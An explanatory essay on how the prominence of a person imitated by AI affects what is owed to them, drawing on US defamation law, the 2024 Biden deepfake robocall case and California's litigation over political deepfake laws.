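# How the public prominence of an imitated person changes what an AI owes them

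## Who is imitated, and what an AI could owe them

AI systems can imitate how real people write, speak and look, often without their knowledge. Imitation means any AI output that reads, sounds or looks like a particular real person, whether or not it deceives anyone. It becomes impersonation when someone presents it in a way that makes an audience believe it came from the real person. A deepfake is realistic synthetic audio, image or video of a real person doing or saying something they did not. American defamation law gives famous people less protection than unknown ones, and people disagree about whether an AI should draw the same distinction when it imitates someone.

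A user might ask a chatbot to "write a first-person apology as X," where X is a sitting president, a film actor, a reporter at a local newspaper or the user's former partner. Most readers would take a written apology from the president for satire. A voice is harder to dismiss, as New Hampshire voters found in January 2024 when they received robocalls imitating President Joe Biden. The actor's apology might pass for a real one, since actors do issue such statements. A fake apology from the reporter for inventing a source could end the reporter's career in a town where few readers would think to check it. The user might keep the former partner's apology private or send it to their mutual friends as proof.

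An apology contains an admission, since anyone who says "I am sorry I lied to you" is admitting that they lied. A user who asks a chatbot to apologize as X is therefore asking it to make X confess to something, whoever X is.

### Principals and third parties

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should weigh the interests of third parties but need not follow their instructions. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect everyone else.

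When Claude negotiates for a user, the person on the other side can object to an offer, and Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward that person without representing their interests. An imitated person usually cannot object. If a user asks for an apology in X's voice, the user describes X, chooses the wrong X apologizes for, and decides where the text goes. X cannot correct a fact, refuse, or ask why the user wants the apology, and may learn of it only after it has circulated. Any protection for X has to come from the developer's decisions beforehand, the model's judgment at the time, or the law afterward.

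Older legal ideas about agents help a little here. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) contrasts computer science, where an agent deals only with whoever gives it an objective, with agency law, which adds the outsider with whom the agent deals on that party's behalf. When an AI imitates X, that outsider is the audience. X looks more like a principal who never hired the agent, because the words go out in X's name but X gave nobody authority to say them. Agency law protects the outsider by assuming that agents warrant their own authority, but this does not give X a say in the conversation.

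People had this problem long before AI. In March 1960 the *New York Times* ran a civil rights advertisement with the names of four Alabama clergymen under the words "We in the south." All four later testified that they had not authorized the use of their names and learned of it only when a city official demanded a retraction. An Alabama jury found them and the newspaper liable for $500,000. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the case in which the law began to give prominent people less protection. The justices cleared the clergymen because nothing showed that they knew of any error in the text. They did not rule on the clergymen's complaint that there was no evidence they had authorized it.

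### Five duties

An AI, or the company behind it, could owe the imitated person several duties. A clear label largely meets those that mainly protect the audience, but it may do nothing to meet those that protect the person.

| Duty | Whom it mainly protects | Does a clear label satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving an audience in X's name | The audience, and X indirectly | Usually |
| Not inventing damaging words or acts | X | Only if readers stop taking them as fact |
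| Not sexualizing or harassing X | X | No |
| Asking X's consent, or honoring X's objection | X | No |
| Labeling the output as AI-made | The audience, and X indirectly | Yes, while the label stays attached |

A chatbot can contribute to deception, and wrong the person it imitates, without lying to anyone. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from "performative" ones, which both speakers know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. A user who asks for an apology in someone else's voice knows that person did not write it, so the chatbot is being honest with the user. The deception begins when the user posts the text as genuine. Anthropic treats that kind of help as a matter of harm avoidance rather than honesty, and the considerations include how likely and severe the harm is, whether anyone consented to it, and how vulnerable the people involved are.

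The most useful legal discussion of invented quotations is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over quotations in a magazine profile that did not match more than 40 hours of taped interviews. In one, he appeared to call himself an "intellectual gigolo." On the tape, he had said that senior analysts found him "a private asset but a public liability." The Court explained that a made-up quotation can injure someone by attributing a false factual claim to them or by suggesting a bad trait or an attitude they do not hold, and a fake apology can easily do both.

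The justices also considered how a reasonable reader would understand the quotations. Some quotations plainly don't report real speech, but this profile gave no such clue and ran in a magazine known for careful fact-checking. By the same logic, an invented apology attributed to the local reporter might be harmless in a student comedy magazine but ruinous as a screenshot of an email.

The duty not to sexualize or harass does not depend on anyone being fooled. A sexual image of a real person can humiliate them even if every viewer knows that software made it. Similarly, a user who sends a former partner a new apology in the partner's own voice every night can harass them, although the partner knows the apologies are imitations.

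Consent is about having control over whether one is imitated, so even a flattering, accurate and clearly labeled imitation can violate it. An opt-in rule lets an AI imitate a person only after they agree, while an opt-out rule lets it do so until they object, which protects only people who find out they are being imitated. But a strict opt-in rule would let a president veto most satire about the presidency.

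### Four groups of people

The four versions of X represent four groups. Politicians hold or seek public office. Celebrities are widely known through entertainment, sport or something similar. Semi-public people, such as journalists, academics or school principals, are known in one field, place or online audience. Private individuals are known only to people who have dealt with them personally.

Prominence here means how many people know of someone. Prominent people often have power and chose to enter public life, but not always. A judge in a rural county can send people to prison and chose a job with that authority, yet most residents could not name her. Millions may recognize a child from a viral clip of a tantrum, though the child has no power and had no choice in the matter. A film actor chose fame but governs nobody. Anyone who thinks an AI owes less to "public" people has to decide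 whether prominence, power or choice is the reason, because the judge, the child and the actor each have a different combination of the three.

"Former partner" also describes a relationship rather than a level of fame, and some senators are someone's former partner. The private case usually differs in where the material comes from. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text by and about any president, but probably on nothing about the user's ex, so the user has to supply the material, most likely from old messages.

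Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tried something close to this with a willing subject. They built a system to imitate one of the authors from ten years of that author's personal messages, then asked the author's friends and colleagues to judge who was real. In 7 of 10 rounds, the judges chose the system over a human friend imitating the same author, a result that could be due to chance. The author had agreed to be imitated, as a former partner would not have. But a message archive also contains other people's words. Wellyanto and colleagues note that when one commercial assistant was connected to personal messages, the strongest public objection was on behalf of the conversation partners, who had never agreed.

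### Sullivan, Gertz and the legal case for treating the famous differently

The idea that fame lowers protection comes mainly from American defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation. It applies directly to only one of the five duties, the duty not to invent damaging words or acts.

The 1960 advertisement described police action against civil rights demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama, and got several details wrong. For instance, it gave the number of times Martin Luther King Jr. had been arrested as seven, when it was four. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the city's police, sued for libel, although the advertisement never named him and only about 35 copies of that day's paper went to Montgomery County. Under Alabama law, the newspaper could defend its factual claims only by proving them true in every particular.

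Justice William Brennan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that the Constitution requires more of a public official who sues over a falsehood about official conduct. The official must prove "actual malice," which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, ill will is not the test. Brennan based the rule on the needs of critics, not on anything about Sullivan, the official who sued. He reasoned that debate on public issues should be "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open," and that such debate inevitably includes some errors. If critics had to guarantee every fact, they would hold back true criticism as well as false.

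Sullivan was a local official with authority over a police force, and fame played no part in the ruling. In a later case the justices tied the "public official" category to actual or apparent responsibility for government affairs, so the obscure judge would almost certainly qualify. Fame became relevant in 1967, three years after Sullivan, when a majority extended the rule to "public figures" who held no office, in cases brought by a university football coach and a former general. In 1971 some justices wanted to apply the rule to anyone caught up in a matter of public interest.

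The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that step in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had shot and killed. The magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, falsely called him a "Leninist," implied that he had a criminal record and said he had helped plan a plot to frame the policeman. The trial judge threw out a $50,000 jury verdict in Gertz's favor because he had not proved actual malice. The justices ruled that he did not have to prove it and sent the case back for a new trial.

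Justice Lewis Powell gave two reasons for protecting private people more than public officials and public figures. One is that private people are less able to answer a lie. A victim's first remedy is to contradict it, and public officials and public figures "usually enjoy significantly greater access to the channels of effective ..." which gives them "a more realistic opportunity to counteract false statements." Private individuals are therefore "more vulnerable to injury."

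Powell's other reason, which he considered more important, is that people in public life have accepted its risks. Someone who seeks office "must accept certain necessary consequences of that involvement in public affairs," including closer scrutiny. Most public figures have likewise sought a prominent role, and so they "invite attention and comment." A private individual has done neither, and has given up "no part of his interest in the protection of his own good name." Private people are therefore "more deserving of recovery" as well as more vulnerable.

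Powell knew that neither reason fits every case. He conceded in a footnote that a reply seldom undoes the harm, because "the truth rarely catches up with a lie." He also allowed the press to assume that public figures had accepted the risk, even though some may not have. He argued that courts needed broad rules because they could not weigh every plaintiff's situation individually. In *Gertz*, prominence is therefore a proxy for whether a person can answer back and whether they chose to be exposed. It remains an open question whether prominence is still a good proxy when an AI does the imitating.

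The opinion also divides public figures into kinds. General public figures have such "pervasive fame or notoriety" that they count as public in all contexts, as a well-known film actor probably would. Limited-purpose public figures have entered, or been drawn into, a particular controversy and count as public only for the issues in it. A local reporter who campaigns against a new stadium might be a public figure in stories about the stadium but not in ones about her marriage. Powell thought that truly involuntary public figures, who did nothing to earn the status, "must be exceedingly rare." The child in the viral clip would have to be one of these or count as private.

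Gertz was a semi-public person. He had published books and led civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and he had never discussed the case with the press. The justices treated him as a private person. For plaintiffs like him, states can set any standard except liability without fault, and they often choose negligence. A private plaintiff who does not prove actual malice can recover only for actual injury, though this includes humiliation and mental anguish.

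Courts still distinguish public figures from private people. In August 2026 a federal jury in Alabama awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a little-known member of a famous college basketball team, after the *New York Times* wrongly placed him at a fatal shooting. According to Mondaq's *Lessons From Kai Spears v. The New York Times Co*, the newspaper argued that Spears was a public figure, but the court held that being near a nationally covered event had not made him one. Negligence was therefore enough for liability, but the jury also found actual malice and added $7.5 million in punitive damages on that basis.

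Not every justice accepts the rule for public figures. In June 2026 the Court declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's request to overturn it. Thomas (2026), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, arguing that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims when defamed. No other justice has shown interest in reconsidering the rule, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*.

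For now, even a sitting president who sues for defamation has to allege actual malice. In November 2026, a Florida judge let part of Donald Trump's $15 billion suit against the *New York Times* proceed, on reasoning that could make the standard easier to meet. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz criticized the judge in *Did A Florida Federal Court Turn The Actual Malice Standard* (2026) for treating reporters who lack an explicit expert opinion on complex tax crimes as if they already doubted their own story.

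The actual malice rule mostly protects people who make mistakes, however, and someone who makes up a confession does so deliberately. In *Masson* the justices held that deliberately changing a person's words counts as knowing falsehood if the change materially alters the meaning. A wholly invented apology for something X never did would seem to meet that test easily if the user passes it off as real. This suggests that fame reduces the president's and the actor's protection against deliberate fakes much less than their protection against careless reporting.

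Proof can still be difficult. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury eventually found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that the writer had not been reckless enough for libel. AI complicates proof further. In *Sullivan*, Brennan looked at what the people responsible for the publication knew, and having the truth in the newspaper's files was not enough to show that they knew it. With a chatbot, the user who orders the apology and posts it is the obvious person whose knowledge to examine. It is much less clear that anyone at the developer knew about it.

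## A president: the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and arranged the recording. A federal regulator, state prosecutors and a voters' group all took legal action against him, and their files contain detailed accounts of how he imitated the president and whom he hurt.

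### Making and tracing the call

The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks. The FCC interviewed Kramer and obtained the emails and texts in which he set up the call. Kramer claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. According to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, he had also worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement, and Kramer said the campaign knew nothing about the call.

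On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that sends recorded calls, to prepare a run of calls for Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician used software from ElevenLabs, which sells AI-generated voices, and sent back two audio versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

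In the recording, the voice complained that Republicans were pushing nonpartisan and Democratic voters to vote in the Republican primary and called this "a bunch of malarkey." Kramer chose the word because it is a Biden catchphrase and "gets people's attention." The voice then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and told listeners that their votes would make a difference then, "not this Tuesday." Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

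The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar, and Biden was not on the ballot, so his supporters were asking people to write in his name. Kramer wanted the call to seem to come from that effort and from a local number, which people are more likely to answer. He searched the federal campaign filings of the group behind the write-in effort and found its treasurer's cell phone number. The FCC withheld her name, but TRT World's *Fake 'Biden' robocall urges New Hampshire Democrats to stay home* identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

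Kramer told Voice Broadcasting to display Sullivan's number as the caller ID. With his permission, the company added a closing sentence, not in the imitated voice, telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, it had placed 9,581 calls.

Kramer assured the magician that the false number made the call untraceable. But phone companies keep records of which company passed them each call, and an industry group used those records to trace the call back to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier in the chain. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation, which identified a related company, Voice Broadcasting, and its client, Kramer. Life answered the FCC's subpoena on February 7, more than two weeks before the magician told his story to NBC News. Kramer publicly accepted responsibility three days after the magician spoke to NBC. Investigators could trace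 the call because Kramer used the phone network. A recording posted from an anonymous social media account might have been much harder to trace.

### A fine for the phone number

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, though news coverage emphasized the fake Biden. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids causing the display of misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC stated that a violation does not depend on the content of the call. Kramer would have broken this law even if he had hired a human impressionist and used Sullivan's number, but it would not have applied if he had displayed his own number, however convincing the voice.

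The FCC did treat the voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive voters, and it treated his misuse of AI as a reason for a heavier penalty. The commissioners started from $1,000 per call and doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. They then multiplied the result by 3,000, the number of calls their staff had checked, which was a little under a third of the total.

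Stimson reported in *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine for Election Interference Deepfake Robocalls* that the FCC approved the fine 4-1. Commissioner Nathan Simington had approved the proposed fine in May but dissented from the final one because he objected to FCC fines in general. In June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fraud penalties in its own proceedings, without a jury. Simington thought this left the FCC's power to fine people unclear. According to Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC's Forfeitures*, he had announced in August that he would dissent from every fine until the agency settled the matter.

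The Supreme Court settled the question in June 2026 by upholding the FCC's procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the justices did so because the agency's fines do not bind anyone by themselves. A person who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins. That person has a right to a jury trial, in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which in Kramer's case gives it until September 2029.

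The Justice Department has sued to collect such a fine before. Its *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction* describes the suit against Scott Rhodes, another sender of robocalls with false numbers, filed eight months after the FCC fined him. Kramer has said he will not pay. An Associated Press report of December 2025, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), mentions his refusal but no suit to collect the money.

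In August 2024 Lingo did agree to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed, and promised stricter checks on its customers. American carriers use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to vouch for the numbers that callers display. Lingo had given Kramer's calls the highest rating, which made it harder for other carriers to spot the false number, the FCC (2024) said when it announced the case. The company said it had no part in producing the calls and had followed the rules, Fortune (2024) reported. Simington wrote in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) that although the matter touched on deepfakes, it was "fundamentally" about the agency's oversight of caller authentication.

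On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC issued its one decision directly about AI voices. The commissioners unanimously confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, an older law that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice," applies to voices made with AI. Kramer's message was a recording, so the law's wording already covered it. The ruling matters more for systems that generate speech during a live call.

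Even so, this law requires consent only from the person who answers the phone, so a voter can agree to receive calls from an AI Biden even if Biden objects. The FCC has since considered loosening the rule. In October 2026 it sought comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organizations use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to cell phones. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026) noted that some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply.

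### The acquittal

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer for both the message and the imitation. He faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each punishable by up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. At his trial in June 2025, Kramer admitted arranging the call. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI in campaigns and had thought of the call as his "one good deed" for the year.

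Kramer also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Prosecutors had tried to keep this argument from the jury, but the judge found it relevant to Kramer's motive and intent, News-Press NOW reported. On the impersonation counts, the defense said that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary (Ramer, 2025).

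The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Jurors did not have to give reasons, so it is hard to know which argument persuaded them, or whether they believed he meant to give a warning.

Biden's fame let Kramer impersonate him without naming him and then rely on the omission in court. Biden's voice and one favorite word were enough to identify him. Someone who imitates an obscure candidate usually has to say the name, or listeners will not know who is supposed to be speaking.

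The charge protected people who were formally candidates, however well known they were, and the defense could plausibly argue that the president was not one. A law that covers "candidates" may therefore exclude a president running as a write-in while covering a little-known candidate for a minor office.

### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that encourages voting, and three New Hampshire voters had sued in March 2024 under the federal Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political calls. Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting settled. Kramer never appeared, so he lost by default and the court took the plaintiffs' factual claims as true.

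In her *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended awarding each voter $7,500. The relevant laws set fixed sums totaling $2,500, which she tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. His acquittal did not protect him, since the civil claims rested on different laws and required only a preponderance of the evidence. On November 21, 2025, the court entered judgment against him for $22,500. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay this either and called the case a publicity stunt.

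All three voters realized the caller was not Biden, and all three voted. The court still treated them as victims of an unlawful attempt to keep them from voting. An imitation can therefore wrong its audience even when it doesn't fool them, at least where the law punishes the attempt.

The judgment is a weaker precedent than the League of Women Voters suggested by calling it "critical," because nobody was arguing the other side by the end of the case. Courts also disagree about whether private groups can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, and Saint-Marc assumed that they could without deciding the question.

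The injunction is more relevant to what an imitated person is owed. Saint-Marc proposed to bar Kramer from sending automated election calls with a recording that convincingly misrepresents someone as saying something they did not say, "without that person's prior express consent." This would give the imitated person a veto, which the fine and the damages did not. It would protect anyone, whether or not they were a candidate or well known, but it would bind only Kramer and cover only election calls.

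### Whom the call wronged

Kramer used Biden's voice without asking, and used it against Biden's own write-in campaign. He deceived listeners with words he invented for Biden and did not label the voice as an imitation. Yet when the FCC listed whom and what Kramer had harmed, it named voters, the public's trust in elections and Sullivan, but not Biden. The plaintiffs in the civil suit were voters and a voters' group. Only the impersonation charges came close to treating the misuse of Biden's identity as a wrong in itself, and they failed.

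This makes some sense, since Biden seems to have lost little. He won the primary as a write-in candidate, and few people would have kept believing that he wanted his supporters to stay home. The remaining objection is that someone used his voice without his consent for a purpose he opposed, which would be true even if no listener had been fooled.

Sullivan had a worse week. She is a semi-public person, well known in New Hampshire politics but hardly known elsewhere. Kramer made the call appear to come from her phone, though he never imitated her voice. The first confused recipient rang her at about 6:17 on Sunday evening, and ten more calls came in by around eight, while she was out to dinner. One woman said that President Biden had called her, and she asked Sullivan to take her off the list. Sullivan went home and tried to correct the message until the primary ended. Thousands of strangers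 had received her private number, which tied her to an attempt to sabotage the campaign she was helping to run.

Kramer could not remember Sullivan's name when investigators asked, but he said he had picked her for her media contacts and "knew" she would "blow it up." If that is true, he put her through this because she could respond publicly. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court reasoned that people in public life need less protection partly because they have access to the media. Sullivan's access probably helped the voters, but using it took two days of her time.

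Kramer set out to influence the voters. Nobody knows how many of them stayed home because of the call, and neither the FCC nor the court needed to find out, because intent was enough for the fine and an attempt was enough for the lawsuit. The three plaintiffs are a poor guide to how many people believed the call, since they cared enough about voting to sue over it and may have been harder to fool than most.

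### Did Biden's fame make it worse?

There is a good case that the president's prominence mattered. The FCC reasoned that a message from the president is likely to carry great weight, whereas a call in Kramer's own voice would have been pointless. Kramer seems to have agreed. He told investigators that an AI version of a known politician's voice produces a "tremendous jump" in responses to polls. He gave no figures to support this impression from his work as a consultant, but he was willing to act on it.

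Fame also made the imitation easier. Hours of a president's speeches are online, and a magician with ordinary software needed little more than an hour to produce a usable copy. Listeners already knew how Biden sounds, whereas most people in New Hampshire would not have recognized even a perfect copy of Sullivan's voice.

The call's authority came from Biden's position as well as his fame. He was the president, the leader of the Democratic Party and the person Democrats were being asked to write in, so they had a special reason to listen to him on this subject. If an equally famous film actor had told them to save their votes, most would have wondered why an actor was explaining election rules.

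Kramer evidently thought that even a president's voice needed local support, so he looked for Sullivan's number. The FCC concluded that the number added "significant legitimacy" to the message. People also trust voices that aren't famous. In its February 2024 ruling, the FCC warned that a cloned voice could persuade someone that a family member needed them to do something. An imitation of her grandson can probably persuade a grandmother to do more than an imitation of a president can. But Kramer could play one fake recording of Biden to thousands of households, while a swindler who imitates relatives needs a new voice for each family.

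The opposite reading is that Biden's fame made the damage easier to undo. Reporters covered the call almost immediately, and on Monday the White House press secretary confirmed that the president had not recorded it. His campaign manager called it disinformation. The state attorney general announced an investigation before the polls opened. A private person whose voice was faked could not expect any of this, and might not hear about the recording for weeks.

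It is hard to tell how much good the denial did. It had about a day to reach the people who had answered the phone on Sunday. Someone who heard the call and read no news before Tuesday would have learned the truth too late to vote. The League had to spend its own money and staff time telling voters that the message was false, even though the White House was saying so too. Most of the people such a denial needs to reach pay little attention to politics, so they are the least likely to see it.

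Both readings can be right, because one is about Biden and the other is about the voters. Biden could repair his own reputation quickly, and his fame helped him do it. The same fame, combined with his office, gave Kramer a way to mislead many voters shortly before they had to act. So even someone who thinks a president is owed less protection than a private person has a reason to be more careful with a president's voice, because the extra care is owed to the audience. The need for that care is strongest when the imitation could pass for real and listeners have little time to check, and much weaker when everyone can tell it is a joke, as with most parody of candidates.

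### Blocked voices and new state laws

ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording within days. Early in 2024 it also introduced "no-go voices," a safeguard meant to detect and stop attempts to clone candidates in presidential or prime ministerial elections, starting with the United States and Britain. This safeguard gives the most prominent people protection that nobody else has, which is the opposite of how American defamation law treats them.

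The reason is partly practical. A company can collect recordings of a few dozen leading candidates and compare new requests with them, but it has no recordings of most private people, and gathering them would raise privacy problems. The list also fits the argument about audiences, because it covers the voices that could mislead the most voters at once.

Blocking imitations of candidates' voices also has drawbacks. A block that works only by recognizing a voice would stop comedy sketches and messages the candidate has approved, as well as robocalls. Someone also has to decide who counts as a candidate, a question Kramer's lawyers raised about Biden. And a list limited to national leaders leaves out state legislators and mayors, whose voters may know their voices and whose denials would get much less coverage. Sullivan would not have been on the list, although a voice filter could not have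 stopped Kramer from using her phone number.

New Hampshire passed two laws on deepfakes in the summer of 2024. House Bill 1596 requires a disclosure on deepfakes of candidates, election officials and parties in the 90 days before an election. It mainly protects voters, and it depends on the political status of whoever is imitated, so a future defendant could again argue that the person was not a candidate. House Bill 1432 makes it a felony to knowingly create or distribute a deepfake of any identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, defame or otherwise harm them, and it lets that person sue.

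The second law applies equally to presidents and private individuals. But it requires a purpose to harm the person shown, which might be hard to prove against someone like Kramer. He said he wanted to warn the public, and the state said he wanted to keep Democrats from voting. On either account, he imitated Biden mainly to get people to listen.

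## A candidate in a parody: the Kamala Harris video and California's deepfake laws

On July 25, 2024, Vice President Kamala Harris released the first official ad of her presidential campaign. The next day Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber known as Mr. Reagan, posted his own version, in which a voice like hers ridiculed her candidacy. Kohls called it a parody, an imitation that mocks or comments on its target. Unlike Kramer's robocall, a parody can succeed without fooling anyone. California passed two laws against political deepfakes after the video spread, and a federal judge ruled against both.

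### How the video lost its label

The imitated voice introduced Harris as the Democratic candidate "because Joe Biden finally exposed his senility at the debate," according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The voice also called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a pupil of "the ultimate deep state puppet." The Decoder reported that Kohls used footage from the real ad but replaced images of Donald Trump and JD Vance with images of Biden.

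Kohls titled the video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY." According to ABC10, he wrote on YouTube that the real ad was so professional that he "had to produce a parody." YouTube marked the video as altered or synthetic. He had about 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube.

Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video that evening with only the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. Swenson (2024) reported in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* that his post had more than 123 million views by Monday. Salon (2024) pointed out that X's rules banned synthetic media that might deceive people and lead to harm. The Harris campaign accused Musk of spreading "manipulated lies."

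By late Sunday, Musk had clarified that the video was a parody, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. He reposted it with Kohls's original caption, Euronews (2024) reported. Nobody knows how many people had thought the video was real by then. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* called it "fairly self-evident" that the video was a parody, but California later told the court that a voter could have believed it.

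Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on July 28 that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal." On September 17 he signed Assembly Bills 2655 and 2839, and Kohls sued the same day.

### What the two laws required

AB 2655 required large online platforms to block "materially deceptive" content about candidates near an election and to label some other content as inauthentic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) described the main duty as removing deepfakes that users reported.

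Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2655 because he held that Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, overrides it. That reason had little to do with parody, and his *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, does not decide whether the law violates free speech. The order protects only X and the video platform Rumble. California had also agreed not to enforce the law, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers.

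AB 2839 applied to the people who distribute deepfakes. For 120 days before an election, it prohibited anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing election content that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not. Three further conditions narrowed the ban:

- Someone had to have created or altered the content digitally.
- It had to look or sound authentic to a reasonable person.
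- It had to be reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning.

Anyone who received such content could sue the person who distributed it, even if that person had only reposted it. A parody was exempt if it carried a notice that it had been manipulated for satire or parody. In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text.

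Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). On August 29, 2025, he ruled against the whole law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). By then the conservative satire site the Babylon Bee and another satirist had joined Kohls's lawsuit.

The main problem was that the law treated speech differently according to its content. It punished a fake that harmed a candidate but not an equally deceptive fake that helped one. A law like this must pass "strict scrutiny," which means the state has to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive way of serving it.

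Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and he cited the New Hampshire robocall as an example of the danger. But he thought the state could have tried narrower measures, such as banning only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or letting only the candidates who were harmed sue. A law about voting procedures might well cover Kramer's robocall, which suggested that voting in the primary would use up a person's vote, but it would not cover the Harris video.

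Mendez also thought that California could rely more on fact-checking. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert replied that platforms already use tools such as Community Notes, which let users add corrections to misleading posts. Mendez found that California had not proved such alternatives inadequate. His finding is easier to accept for a video posted three months before an election than for a call made two days before one, because there is more time to correct the video.

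The law was also too vague. Mendez gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please some voters and anger others. Even California's lawyer would not say at the hearing whether the Harris video broke the law.

Mendez went too far in the 2024 order when he wrote that *Sullivan* protects even deliberate lies about the government. *Sullivan* bars libel suits on behalf of the government itself, but it lets an official sue over a knowing lie about the official personally. Mendez himself noted that people in deepfakes can still sue for defamation, so his ruling left Harris some legal protection.

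California appealed in September 2025, and the briefs filed in early 2026 concern AB 2655. National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) described that appeal as still pending in July. Mendez's August 2025 decision is therefore the latest ruling on AB 2839, and it stops California from enforcing the law against the people who sued.

### Does a label kill the joke?

Mendez became more hostile to compulsory labels as the case went on. In 2024 he objected mainly to their size, because the required text would have filled the frame of Kohls's video. He thought a better-designed rule might be constitutional. He left in force a rule for audio recordings that required a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes.

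By 2025 Mendez had decided that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke," and he blocked the audio rule as well. California suggested dropping the size requirement for disclaimers. Mendez answered that the remaining rule would still require labels on jokes but not on a humorless video made to deceive people. His reasoning leaves some room for a law that requires labels on all deceptive content, though he also held that the state needs a very strong reason to make satirists say anything.

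Kohls's argument about size is more convincing than his argument about the joke, because he had put "PARODY" in his own title and plenty of people evidently still found the video funny. But the title was outside the picture, so Musk could share the video without it. A notice inside the picture would have stayed with the video when Musk posted it, but the notice that is hardest to remove is also the one most likely to spoil the video.

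New Mexico faces a similar challenge. In August 2026, the Babylon Bee sued over a state law that requires disclaimers on deceptive AI content in campaigns, with fines of up to $20,000. According to Townhall's *Here's Why the Babylon Bee Is Suing New Mexico* (2026), the state's attorney general had called the requirement "likely unconstitutional on its face" for satire and parody. The commission that enforces the law called the suit baseless, saying it had never enforced the disclaimer rule against anyone.

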